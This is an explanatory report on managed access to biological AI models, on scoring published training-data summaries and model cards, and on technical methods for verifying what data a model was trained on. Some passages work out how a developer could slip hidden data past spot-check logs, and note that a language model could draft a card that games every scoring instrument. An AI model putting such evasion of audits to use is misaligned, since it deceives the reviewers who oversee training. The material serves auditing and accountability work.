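Hugging Face gave up on access controls for GPT-4chan because it couldn't be sure they would keep out everyone who might misuse the model. NTI's framework for managed access to biological AI tools, published in January 2026, aims only to make misuse less likely while preserving access for legitimate researchers. Its rules depend on how risky the tool is and on whether users get the full model (code, data and weights) or only API access.

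| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Large general model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, but probably wouldn't work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
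| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks become stricter with each level. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer might verify an email address and a link to a relevant institution. To establish a reason for access, it might look at an identity document or hold a video call, and check the user's publications. For a specific project, it would ask for proof of funding or contact a colleague who knows the plans. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid users from passing the model on.

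Three factors raise a model's risk level: new experimental data that nobody else has, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to generalise across many organisms. A provenance record helps determine the level because it documents the first. The vaccine institute's model from the previous section, with its new laboratory measurements, would probably be at level 4, but the institute's own ban on exporting the weights is stricter than NTI's rules.

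The record also matters because releasing data can amount to releasing the model. NTI points out that anyone with the code, the training data, enough skill and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. A developer who withholds the weights but publishes everything else is relying on the cost of training to stop others from reproducing the model.

An API can also widen access, since many scientists lack the hardware or programming skill to run a large model. It also lets the developer watch for unusual patterns of requests. But judging whether users are legitimate takes staff and money that a small university laboratory may not have, and the usual signs of legitimacy favour researchers at rich, established institutions. NTI's interviewees therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person to make the decisions instead of an automatic check.

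CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, faces this problem with its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system that will combine data and tools from many sources. CEPI is designing managed access into the system from the start, and describes fair access for responsible users anywhere in the world as a key challenge. It discussed the system at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

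A rival proposal relies less on the model and more on checking its users. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of customer checks, inspired by banks' rules against money laundering. They argue that keyword filters and output screening suit biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. This objection is serious for a vaccine institute that relies on checked answers, although screening can still catch requests involving known dangers. Neither scheme can stop people from approximating a restricted tool with public papers and open software, which the Frontier Model Forum expects AI systems to make easier.

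### How many biological models have safeguards

Most developers of biological models release them without restrictions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from February 2026, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them, a risk assessment before release for 2.5%, and tests for dangerous abilities for 2.3%.

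In the survey, 95% of large general-purpose language models had at least one safeguard, and they account for more than half of all the models with safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models had any, which is about 17 models, and roughly six of those filtered their training data. Of all the models surveyed, 46% had open training data, 23% had open weights, and 3.8% were available only through an API.

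These figures don't show how many dangerous models lack protection. Many of the models do harmless work and would be at NTI's level 1, where no safeguard is necessary. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the language model identified, but may not have noticed all those it missed. A developer may also have assessed the risks without writing about it. Epoch AI didn't judge whether the safeguards worked.

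A smaller index gives a better idea of the danger. In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading biological tools. They rated 13 "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for needing a closer look, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. So about half of the leading tools warranted attention, which makes the low rate of risk assessments harder to excuse. RAND is now building a continuously updated version with a calculator that will let developers estimate their own model's risk from its features and release plans, though RAND says the calculator won't work as a safety certificate.

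### A checklist for release

A developer can use the checklist below before release, and a funder or host platform can ask for the same documents. Some answers rule out only open weights, so the developer could still offer the model to vetted users or through an API. An answer of "we don't know" to a question about a serious danger should also stop a release.

| Question | Document to consult | Answer that should stop release |
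|---|---|---|
| Could the developer lawfully hold and use the data? | Provenance record, with the legal basis for personal data | The developer knows of unlawful material or has no legal basis, and hasn't resolved the problem |
| Can the model repeat personal details? | Memorisation results for each sensitive source | Testers extracted private details about real people |
| Did hazardous data go into the model? | Filtering statement, or the hazard grade of data kept on purpose | For open weights: yes, and nobody has tested what the model learned |
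| What can the model do with outside safeguards off? | Report of capability tests on the full-size model | For open weights: it passes the developer's danger threshold |
| What could others make of it? | Report of hostile fine-tuning, including on the kind of material removed | For open weights: the modified model passes the threshold, or nobody tried |
| Which safeguards will remain? | System card, with results from outside testers | The case for release depends on a safeguard that users can remove or that testers often defeat |
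| Who will get access? | Access plan and licence | The model needs vetted users, but nobody has the time or money to vet them |
| Did reviewers object? | Record of the internal and outside reviews | An urgent objection has no written answer |
| Do the documents describe this model? | Dated card, with the version and a hash of the weights | The card describes an earlier version, or won't be public until after the release |

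## Judging whether a published card says enough

A funder or host platform working through that checklist may find all the documents in place but learn little from them. Before anyone tests whether the documents are true, reviewers can score every developer's document against the same set of questions.

### 242 questions about one form

The most detailed instrument of this kind covers the EU's public summary of training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) split each field of the official template into single questions, 242 in all. The field for the provider's name and contact details, for example, becomes four questions: whether the name is there, whether it identifies a particular organisation, whether contact details are there, and whether they lead to more than a general company address.

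Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which measures whether readers can find the information, understand it and act on it. A reviewer gives each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies that by a weight from 1 to 25. A list of the main websites crawled has a weight of 25, and a correctly formatted date has a weight of 1. The reviewer skips questions that don't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving those fields blank.

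The weights reflect the researchers' own judgement of what matters, and another team could reasonably choose others. Only four of the 242 questions concern the removal of illegal content, and none concerns hazardous data.

### One score worked by hand

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, now grades summaries as they appear. Its *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the results for one OpenAI model. The table rebuilds the transparency score from those results for data processing, the part of the form about copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

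| Quality | Questions and weights | Points won | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Did OpenAI say whether it had signed the Code of Practice (3)? Did it describe measures against illegal content (15)? | 3 + 7.5 | 18 |
| Clarity | Is everything in the answer on opt-outs relevant (18)? | 18 | 18 |
| Consistency | Does this part agree with the rest of the documentation (3)? | 3 | 3 |
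| Correctness | Are the three answers accurate (3, 18 and 15)? | 36 | 36 |
| Total | | 67.5 | 75 |

OpenAI scored 67.5 out of 75 points, or 90%. It got half marks on illegal content because it wrote that its measures "may include" certain methods, without stating that it had used them. These figures add up only if the reviewers left out the optional boxes.

OpenAI scored 48 of 84 points (57%) for usefulness in the same part. It lost 18 points for not describing how it handles datasets with their own opt-out systems, and another 18 for not explaining how it keeps up with people's requests about their rights.

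Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* instead divides total points won by total points available, which fits the published figures better. The eight sections of the summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, average 95% for transparency, but the published overall score is 92.9%. Pooling the points gives a long section, such as the one on public datasets, more weight than a short one.

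### The first five documents

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then searched more widely and found four summaries from smaller developers, and a file from Microsoft that resembled the template but wasn't presented as the legal document.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main fault |
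|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Some irrelevant detail |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Sends readers to other papers for its list of datasets |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | One field missing, with its answer in the next |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Whole parts of the form missing |

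The Microsoft file includes a question about whether public data was used to train the model. Microsoft responds that it follows the laws on personal information, which doesn't answer the question.

Bria AI's high marks need more careful interpretation. The company trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data, so the company could score well while disclosing little. The score measures how well a developer answered the questions that applied to it, so the developers of two models with the same score may have told the public very different amounts.

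The grading could also have been more independent. One researcher scored each document and the other checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Having both researchers score the documents separately would have better shown how much the scores depend on who assigns them.

### What the large providers have published since

In March the leading developers had still not published any summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The approach of enforcement on 2 August prompted developers to publish them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by early December. All six companies from the January search have now published at least one. In August the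 lab found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published summaries too.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives marks for 64 of the summaries. The table shows one summary from each large provider, with the current marks for Apertus for comparison.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency on public datasets | Usefulness on crawled data |
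|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | 90% | 97% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | 71% | 62% | 51% | 39% |
| Microsoft, MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 70% | 50% | 54% | 39% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 47% | 46% | 24% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 53% | 6% | 39% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 58% | 49% | 41% | 24% |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 57% | 51% | 7% | 39% |
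| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 54% | 58% | 47% | 39% |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 53% | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | 43% | 41% | 54% | 0% |

The big companies' summaries are weakest on where the data came from, which is mainly what they are meant to disclose. In August, the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. Each version is a separate crawl, so a site owner who knew the version could check whether it included her pages. The lab also found that xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

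Small developers with far less money scored much better. The French company Pleias scored highest, with 97% on both scales. The form is therefore not too hard to fill in, although a large company facing copyright lawsuits has more reason to be vague.

The lab's preliminary analysis also lists 46 models that should have a summary but for which it found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these summaries may exist but be hard to find. OpenAI links its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab found several other companies' pages by accident. Readers who do find a summary may not be able to tell that there was an earlier edition. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is labelled version 1 and dated 29 July, but the lab had already graded an edition dated 26 June.

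### OpenAI's disclosure in California

California's AB 2013 requires less detail than the EU does, and OpenAI's statement under it shows how a disclosure can be formally complete yet tell readers almost nothing. Orr reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that OpenAI lists public internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data labelled by people or provided by users. Copyright holders can't tell from the statement whether OpenAI used their work, and Orr adds that it doesn't make clear whether private information was captured.

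The list, like the phrase "filtered for quality and safety", gives a reviewer too little to check. It would fit our hypothetical company whether it had trained on its forum posts, pirated textbooks and virology papers or removed all three. The list would also fit most rival chatbots, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

The European form makes vagueness easier to see because it has a box for each answer. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to tick yes or no to show whether it had commercial licences from rights-holders. It ticked neither and added a third box marked "Other", with a note about "broad partnerships". It answered "no" to whether it had trained the model on users' interactions with that model, presumably because a new model has no users yet. That answer is misleading on its own, because two rows below OpenAI says that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and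 Codex.

The form permits some of this vagueness. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, which counts as a complete answer even though the real figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for settling on broad ranges.

### What the wider surveys measured

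Earlier surveys mostly recorded whether a card existed and what headings it had. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Blankvoort and colleagues cite the Liang team's finding that only 44.2% of models had a card, and that the cards varied widely in structure and content.

Chae and colleagues found a card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. Liang's team looked far beyond the most popular models, so this doesn't show that documentation has improved. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the depth of documentation, so a hospital can't assume that a widely used model is well documented. Who made the model mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

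Chae and colleagues measured depth by counting safety-related keywords, which is quick but crude. A card can score higher by warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests. The 256 cards that mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks could include both long test reports and one-line disclaimers.

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, automates more of the judgement. Its creators first examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about use alone. They then built a program that searches the web for a model's documentation. Three language models label each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the program takes the majority label. Grading 50 models cost less than $3. Training data counts for 15% of a model's total score.

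The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* works in nearly the opposite way. A team led from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) spent a year on the 2025 edition, dealing directly with the companies and checking by hand everything that AI agents had found. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 41 out of 100, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that training data remains opaque.

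The Atlas and the Index give very different marks for OpenAI's descriptions of its data:

- On the live site of the AI Transparency Atlas, GPT-5 scores 86.7% for data. Full marks for the training dataset and its processing, with nothing for the third and smallest item, would give exactly that figure.
- In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the slightly older o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gets one point out of 20 on training data. The point is for naming its web crawler and explaining how to block it.

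OpenAI described the filtering for these models in much the same words, so most of the gap probably comes from the graders. The Index gives no credit for the phrase "rigorous filtering". It requires a list of every processing method, and its invented example of a good answer lists six steps, including the removal of child abuse images. The Index is the better guide here because it gives its reasons beside each mark, so a reader can disagree with them.

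Scoring can also reward small differences in detail. OpenAI got no point for a sentence about public data, partners, users and trainers, because it was unclear how the data was acquired. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for a somewhat fuller passage that distinguishes between data from paid contractors, data from users who opted in and data generated inside the company, and describes the company's crawler.

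A high score on the Index doesn't guarantee that a developer has made its other disclosures. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 models among those missing European summaries.

### Grading a filtering statement

Our company would earn little credit under any of these instruments for its 150-word statement about the virology papers. In the European form, the statement could go in the optional box at the end, where the relevant questions each have a weight of 1. It might even lose points under the item on illegal content, which includes a question with a weight of 15 that deducts points for details about how the developer selected its data.

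The Index also penalizes justified secrecy about hazardous data. It gives a point for describing the training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, so a vaccine institute that rightly withholds the source of its most dangerous measurements would lose that point.

A reviewer who cares about hazardous data therefore needs different questions but can keep the scoring method. Each of the six items that a filtering statement needs (the hazard, the method, the error rates, the share removed, the effect and what was left in) can score 0, 0.5 or 1. With equal weights, the filtering sentence in the gpt-oss card would score 0.5 for the hazard and 0.5 for the method, for a total of 1 out of 6. *Deep Ignorance* would score about 5.5, losing half a point because its account of what was left in is incomplete. The GPT-6 Astra card would score 0. A redaction should count as an answer if the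 developer says what kind of detail it withheld and why.

### Whether reasons matter more than lists

Orr thinks that even a much more detailed list would not be enough, because knowing what is in a dataset doesn't tell anyone why it is there or how to contest the choice. For example, outsiders don't know how the big companies' crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Developers also write their documentation afterwards and present each step as leading to the next, so readers can't see that someone could have decided otherwise.

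This objection has some merit in our company's case. A list would show that the company removed 6,200 papers, but not whether anyone argued for keeping the vaccine studies among them, or whether the engineers set the threshold to protect the public or the model's score on a biology test.

Others defend short, uniform disclosures. The European Commission presents its template as a "common minimal baseline". Maynard, a blogger who collects the summaries into a dataset, accepts that any one of them can reveal little and thinks their value, if any, comes from comparing them. Asking for more also has practical limits. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a Californian bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted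 works, and he argues that the burden would entrench the largest companies.

Reasons are a poor substitute for lists, though Orr is right about what lists leave out. A company can invent a good reason after the event, and reviewers can't easily compare reasons. A list at least commits the company to claims that someone may later show to be wrong. It is also easier to show that a disclosure is vague, as Orr complains, when a form requires domain names and the company answers with "region-specific portals".

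Every developer could fill in the same short form and, with little extra work, add a sentence explaining each of the few choices that people are most likely to dispute, such as keeping a health forum in the training data or setting a filter's threshold. If the developer takes each explanation from a dated entry in its provenance record, written when it made the choice, it has less chance to revise its reasons later.

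### How a false card can score well

OpenAI received 67.5 transparency points for data processing, 36 of them for correctness, although the reviewers hadn't checked its data. The AI Accountability Lab explains that reviewers assume an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. They keep the questions about accuracy so that they can lower the mark if an error is found.

Suppose another company copied OpenAI's answers and changed only "may include" to "include". Its answer on illegal content would earn 15 points instead of 7.5, and its transparency score for data processing would rise from 90% to 100%. If the company had never run any of those filters, its false statement would score higher than a cautious true one.

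The other instruments have the same weakness. The Index gives points for what a company discloses, the Atlas gives points for what its program finds online, and a keyword count goes up even if the sentence containing the keyword is false. A developer that knows the questions can tailor its card to them, and a language model could take a few minutes to draft a card that scores well on every instrument.

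One question in the Index is whether any outside organisation has direct access to the training data, and the developer has to name at least one. This comes closer to testing whether the record is true. Stanford CRFM found no such organisation named by OpenAI. A named organisation might never have looked at the data, but a reviewer could at least ask it what it had found.

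## Testing whether the record is true

A reviewer who doubts a developer's account can examine the training data, the records of the training run or the finished model. The less access the developer gives, the weaker the tests. Our company's filtering statement is a useful test case. In it, the company claims to have removed 6,200 hazardous virology papers before pretraining and estimates that 540 remain.

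### With the training data in hand

Fingerprint matching is the check that takes the least effort for a reviewer who already has a list of what should be absent. Ordinary hashes find only exact copies, so developers use MinHash to find near copies of a text. A program cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, hashes every run and keeps a small selection of the results. Two documents with mostly the same wording will have mostly the same selection, so the program can pick out likely matches without comparing every pair of documents.

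Reflection AI used MinHash on all the pretraining data for its Beam model, then compared the likely pairs more closely, accepting some false matches for speed. It did this to remove duplicates, but a developer with such a system could also search its whole corpus for a reviewer's list of several thousand papers with little extra work. Similar methods exist for images. *ViCo* (2026), which describes a model that redraws charts, reports checking a pool of 60,000 images for identical files, perceptual fingerprints that differ in at most four positions, and pictures that another model scores as very similar.

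Matching against a list, as in the LAION-5B check, finds only listed items and close matches. There is no shared list of hazardous texts, and even with one, matching would miss a translated or reworded paper, so somebody has to read documents.

Suppose that one document in a million is hazardous. A corpus of 410 million, about the size of the web data in *Deep Ignorance*, then holds about 410 of them. If a reviewer reads n documents at random, the chance of missing every hazardous one is

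(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The probability that a sample of n documents contains no hazardous ones falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. At a minute per document, one person would need 25 working years to read that many. A reviewer who instead reads 10,000 documents and finds nothing hazardous can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 123,000 hazardous documents in the corpus.

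A classifier can check all 410 million documents, but if its false alarm rate is 0.1%, it will flag about 410,000 harmless ones. If it also catches 90% of the hazardous documents, that adds only 369, so about one in 1,100 flagged documents is hazardous.

Sampling and classification work much better together. A reviewer who reads a random sample of the documents a classifier flags needs only about 3,300 for a 95% chance of seeing a hazardous one, which takes about 55 hours. The reviewer should use a different classifier from the one the developer used for filtering, because the developer's would probably miss the same papers again.

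All these checks apply to the files the developer handed over. They can't show that the developer trained the model on those files, or that it used no other data.

### Proof of training data

To connect the files to the model, a reviewer needs records from the training run, especially checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save along the way. Repeating the whole run would be the most direct test, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Small random differences between chips also mean that even a faithful repeat produces slightly different weights.

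Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem of "proof of training data" and proposed a cheaper solution. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then takes three steps:

1. **Recompute the starting point.** The developer must derive the run's random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document produces a completely different order, so the developer can't easily find another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
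2. **Test for fresh memories.** A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier takes 1% of the data from each stretch of training and checks that the improvement appears at the right checkpoint.
3. **Rerun suspicious stretches.** If the weights moved unusually far between two checkpoints, the verifier repeats that stretch and compares the results.

Not counting reruns, the first two steps add about 1.3% to the computing cost of training, or $130,000 for a $10 million run.

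Choi and colleagues tested several kinds of cheating on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one, the developer hides the data used early in a run by replacing the start of that run with the start of another. The verifier sees a sudden jump in the weights where the runs join, and finds that the model after the join has not memorized the data reported before it. The memory test also detects invented checkpoints and claims to have used more data than the developer did, even when the shortfall in a stretch of training is small.

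Hidden additions are harder to catch, and they matter most for our company's claim. The memory test can't detect them because the verifier doesn't have the hidden documents. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of computer code to one stretch of training, only the size of the weight change and a rerun revealed it. They acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape detection. The 6,200 virology papers make up 0.0005% of our company's training tokens, so a developer who trained on them but handed over a dataset without them would probably pass.

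The method also requires the verifier to see the developer's most valuable secrets and have hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training, so nobody can specify the data in advance.

### Tamper-evident logs

A record that the developer writes during training is harder to fake than one assembled afterwards. A common form is the hash tree. The developer hashes each document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, then signs and publishes it. Any later change to a document changes the final hash. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applies this to the data and settings of a training run. The developer can show that a document is in a tree of 410 million documents by revealing only 29 hashes.

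The most advanced version so far is a signed log of every training step. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, along with hashes of the data. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain. The program then picks about 1% of the steps at random and repeats them to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change. The developer learns which steps will be repeated only after committing to the results.

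In Liu and Sharma's tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. It almost always caught undeclared additions, removals and substitutions in the amounts that earlier research suggests are enough to corrupt a model. An outsider can check the log without seeing the data or the training method, which removes one of the main objections to the 2023 proposal.

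The high catch rate depends on the cheating being spread out, as it was in these tests. If a developer puts hidden data into 300 steps, the chance that the program repeats none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if each step covers 4 million tokens, all 62 million tokens of our company's hazardous papers would fit into 16 steps, and the chance of escaping detection would be 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the program would have to repeat about 17% of all steps, which would take much more computation.

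Reviewers can also use the log for what Liu and Sharma call exclusion queries. The log contains a short hash of every run of words above a chosen length, so a reviewer can hash a passage and search for the result. If the hash is missing and the log is accurate, the model didn't train on that passage in the logged run. This is the closest any method comes to proving that a passage wasn't used, but it works only for exact wording that the reviewer already has. Like a published list of hashes, the log could also reveal which hazardous papers a developer had trained on, so it belongs in the confidential annex.

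### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A developer controls its own computers, so a reviewer needs a reason to trust the logging program. Liu and Sharma hide the program's secret keys inside scrambled software and assume that the developer can't copy or alter that software. This assumption may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, but it is weak for a large company with a strong reason to cheat.

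Secure hardware offers a firmer basis for checking the record. When a program starts in the chip's protected area, the chip hashes it and signs a statement that this program ran, using a secret key the manufacturer put in the chip. This process is called attestation. If the program is the training code, it can add hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced to the statement. The hash of the weights is essential because without it, the developer could train the model further on another machine and release the result under the same statement.

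Bloomfield and colleagues call the same technology confidential computing and describe it as a way to hide sensitive data even from system administrators. They warn that it adds cost and complexity and needs hardware that academic researchers can't easily get. Reviewers also have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has broken the chip's security. A signed record can still be false, because the chip will sign the hash of a file labelled "web text, filtered" even if the file contains the virology papers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that verifying training is of little use without credible claims about the data.

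Instead of relying on a chip, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists several uses in training. A developer could prove that it carried out every step correctly on data it had committed to in advance. It could also prove that it trained with differential privacy as declared, which would let outsiders check much of a claim like VaultGemma's.

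Proving every training step is still far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that needs up to a second per step for a model of 10 million parameters, which is far smaller than today's chatbots. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that even proofs about a finished model's answers, a much smaller job than proving its training, cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it covers sells such proofs.

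Another kind of proof takes less computation because it skips the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer can prove to an auditor how well a model predicts chosen passages without revealing the weights. An auditor could use this to test a private model on hazardous text. The proof would establish the score, but the auditor would still have to work out what the score implies about the training data.

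### Guessing from the model alone

Most outsiders have only the finished model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied whether someone with a data record and access to a model can tell if the record was in the model's training data. For language models, the usual test measures how well the model predicts a text, since it tends to do better on text it has seen. But a model also predicts simple or formulaic text well, even if it hasn't seen it.

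Researchers measure these tests by AUC, the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Much of the recent work uses the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI because the institute publishes their training data, so researchers can check their guesses against it.

The results are poor. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52 for five published methods on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged 0.68. Part of the difference comes from the documents tested, since *OLMo-Detect* found curated mathematics problems far easier to detect than other text. When the training documents and the outside documents differed in other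 ways, such as date or style, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a test with a high AUC may only be distinguishing old documents from new ones.

More computing power improves membership inference only a little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for comparison with their targets, but the attacks' AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

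Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They sorted documents into 7,814 closely matched pairs, randomly chose one document from each pair, and inserted the chosen documents when they repeated a late stage of training for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The institute had already released a model from the same run without the insertions, which gave the researchers an almost perfect comparison that no real accuser would have.

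Even so, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of documents outside the training data, they caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. If 0.2% of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flags would have been wrong. A patient who wants to know whether our company used her one forum post can't get a reliable answer this way.

The forum's owner has better prospects, because weak evidence can be combined across a collection. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Repetition also helped, and they identified about 79% of papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Most of the effect remained after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

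But the owner would need a good comparison model and similar posts that the company had never collected. If the only comparison model is an earlier checkpoint, the number of pairs needed rises from 13 to 87. A poor choice of outside documents can also invalidate the test. The retrained model got better at scientific papers it had never seen because it had read others like them, and this improvement was nearly twice as large as the effect of having seen a particular paper. A careless comparison could therefore lead the owner to accuse a developer who had used none of the documents in question.

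Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that outsiders cannot use these tests to prove that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. To convince a judge, an accuser must show how often the test gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the text. That requires a copy of the model trained without the disputed text, which outsiders can't make. Comparing the published text with unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem, because other people quote and discuss a published text, and the model may have learned from those quotations and discussions.

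Developers can also easily dispute membership inference tests. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag data that closely resembles the training data but was not part of it. An accused developer can therefore discredit an auditor by showing that the same test flags documents the developer never used.

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is much stronger evidence that it was trained on that passage, since this would hardly happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues accept it as proof, but models never reproduce most of their training documents this way.

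### Marker strings

A data owner can prepare for the problem by planting something in the data that could have come from nowhere else. Suppose our forum's owner adds a random nine-digit number to a page before the company's crawler arrives. Later she compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random ones. If the model wasn't trained on the page, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank first, so if she accuses the company only when it does, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if she accuses the company whenever the real number ranks among the top k of N candidates, that chance is at most k/N. She doesn't need to know how the company trained the model, which is why Zhang and colleagues accept this method too.

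Getting the model to remember the number is harder. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with planted text and found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Models can also forget planted text that doesn't appear again in training. A model trained on 12 trillion tokens would almost certainly not remember one number on one page.

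Repeating the number should help, but developers remove repeated text. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which removing exact duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Slightly altered copies still add to memorisation, about 0.8 times as much as exact ones, so the owner could vary the text around the number, though a MinHash search might find those copies too. She could also put a different number on each of the forum's thousands of pages and combine the ranks, since each rank alone would be weak evidence.

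Fine-tuning data are easier to mark than pretraining data because there is less other text to dilute the mark. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, had a language model lightly edit a dataset so that 250 randomly chosen pairs of words appeared together more often than usual. They then fine-tuned other models on it and checked whether those pairs appeared together in 20,000 generated answers. With a 5% limit on false accusations, the method detected the dataset in 58 of 60 runs, while the best competing method that also needed only the model's answers detected it in 36. The signal remained detectable when the marked text was less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues didn't test pretraining.

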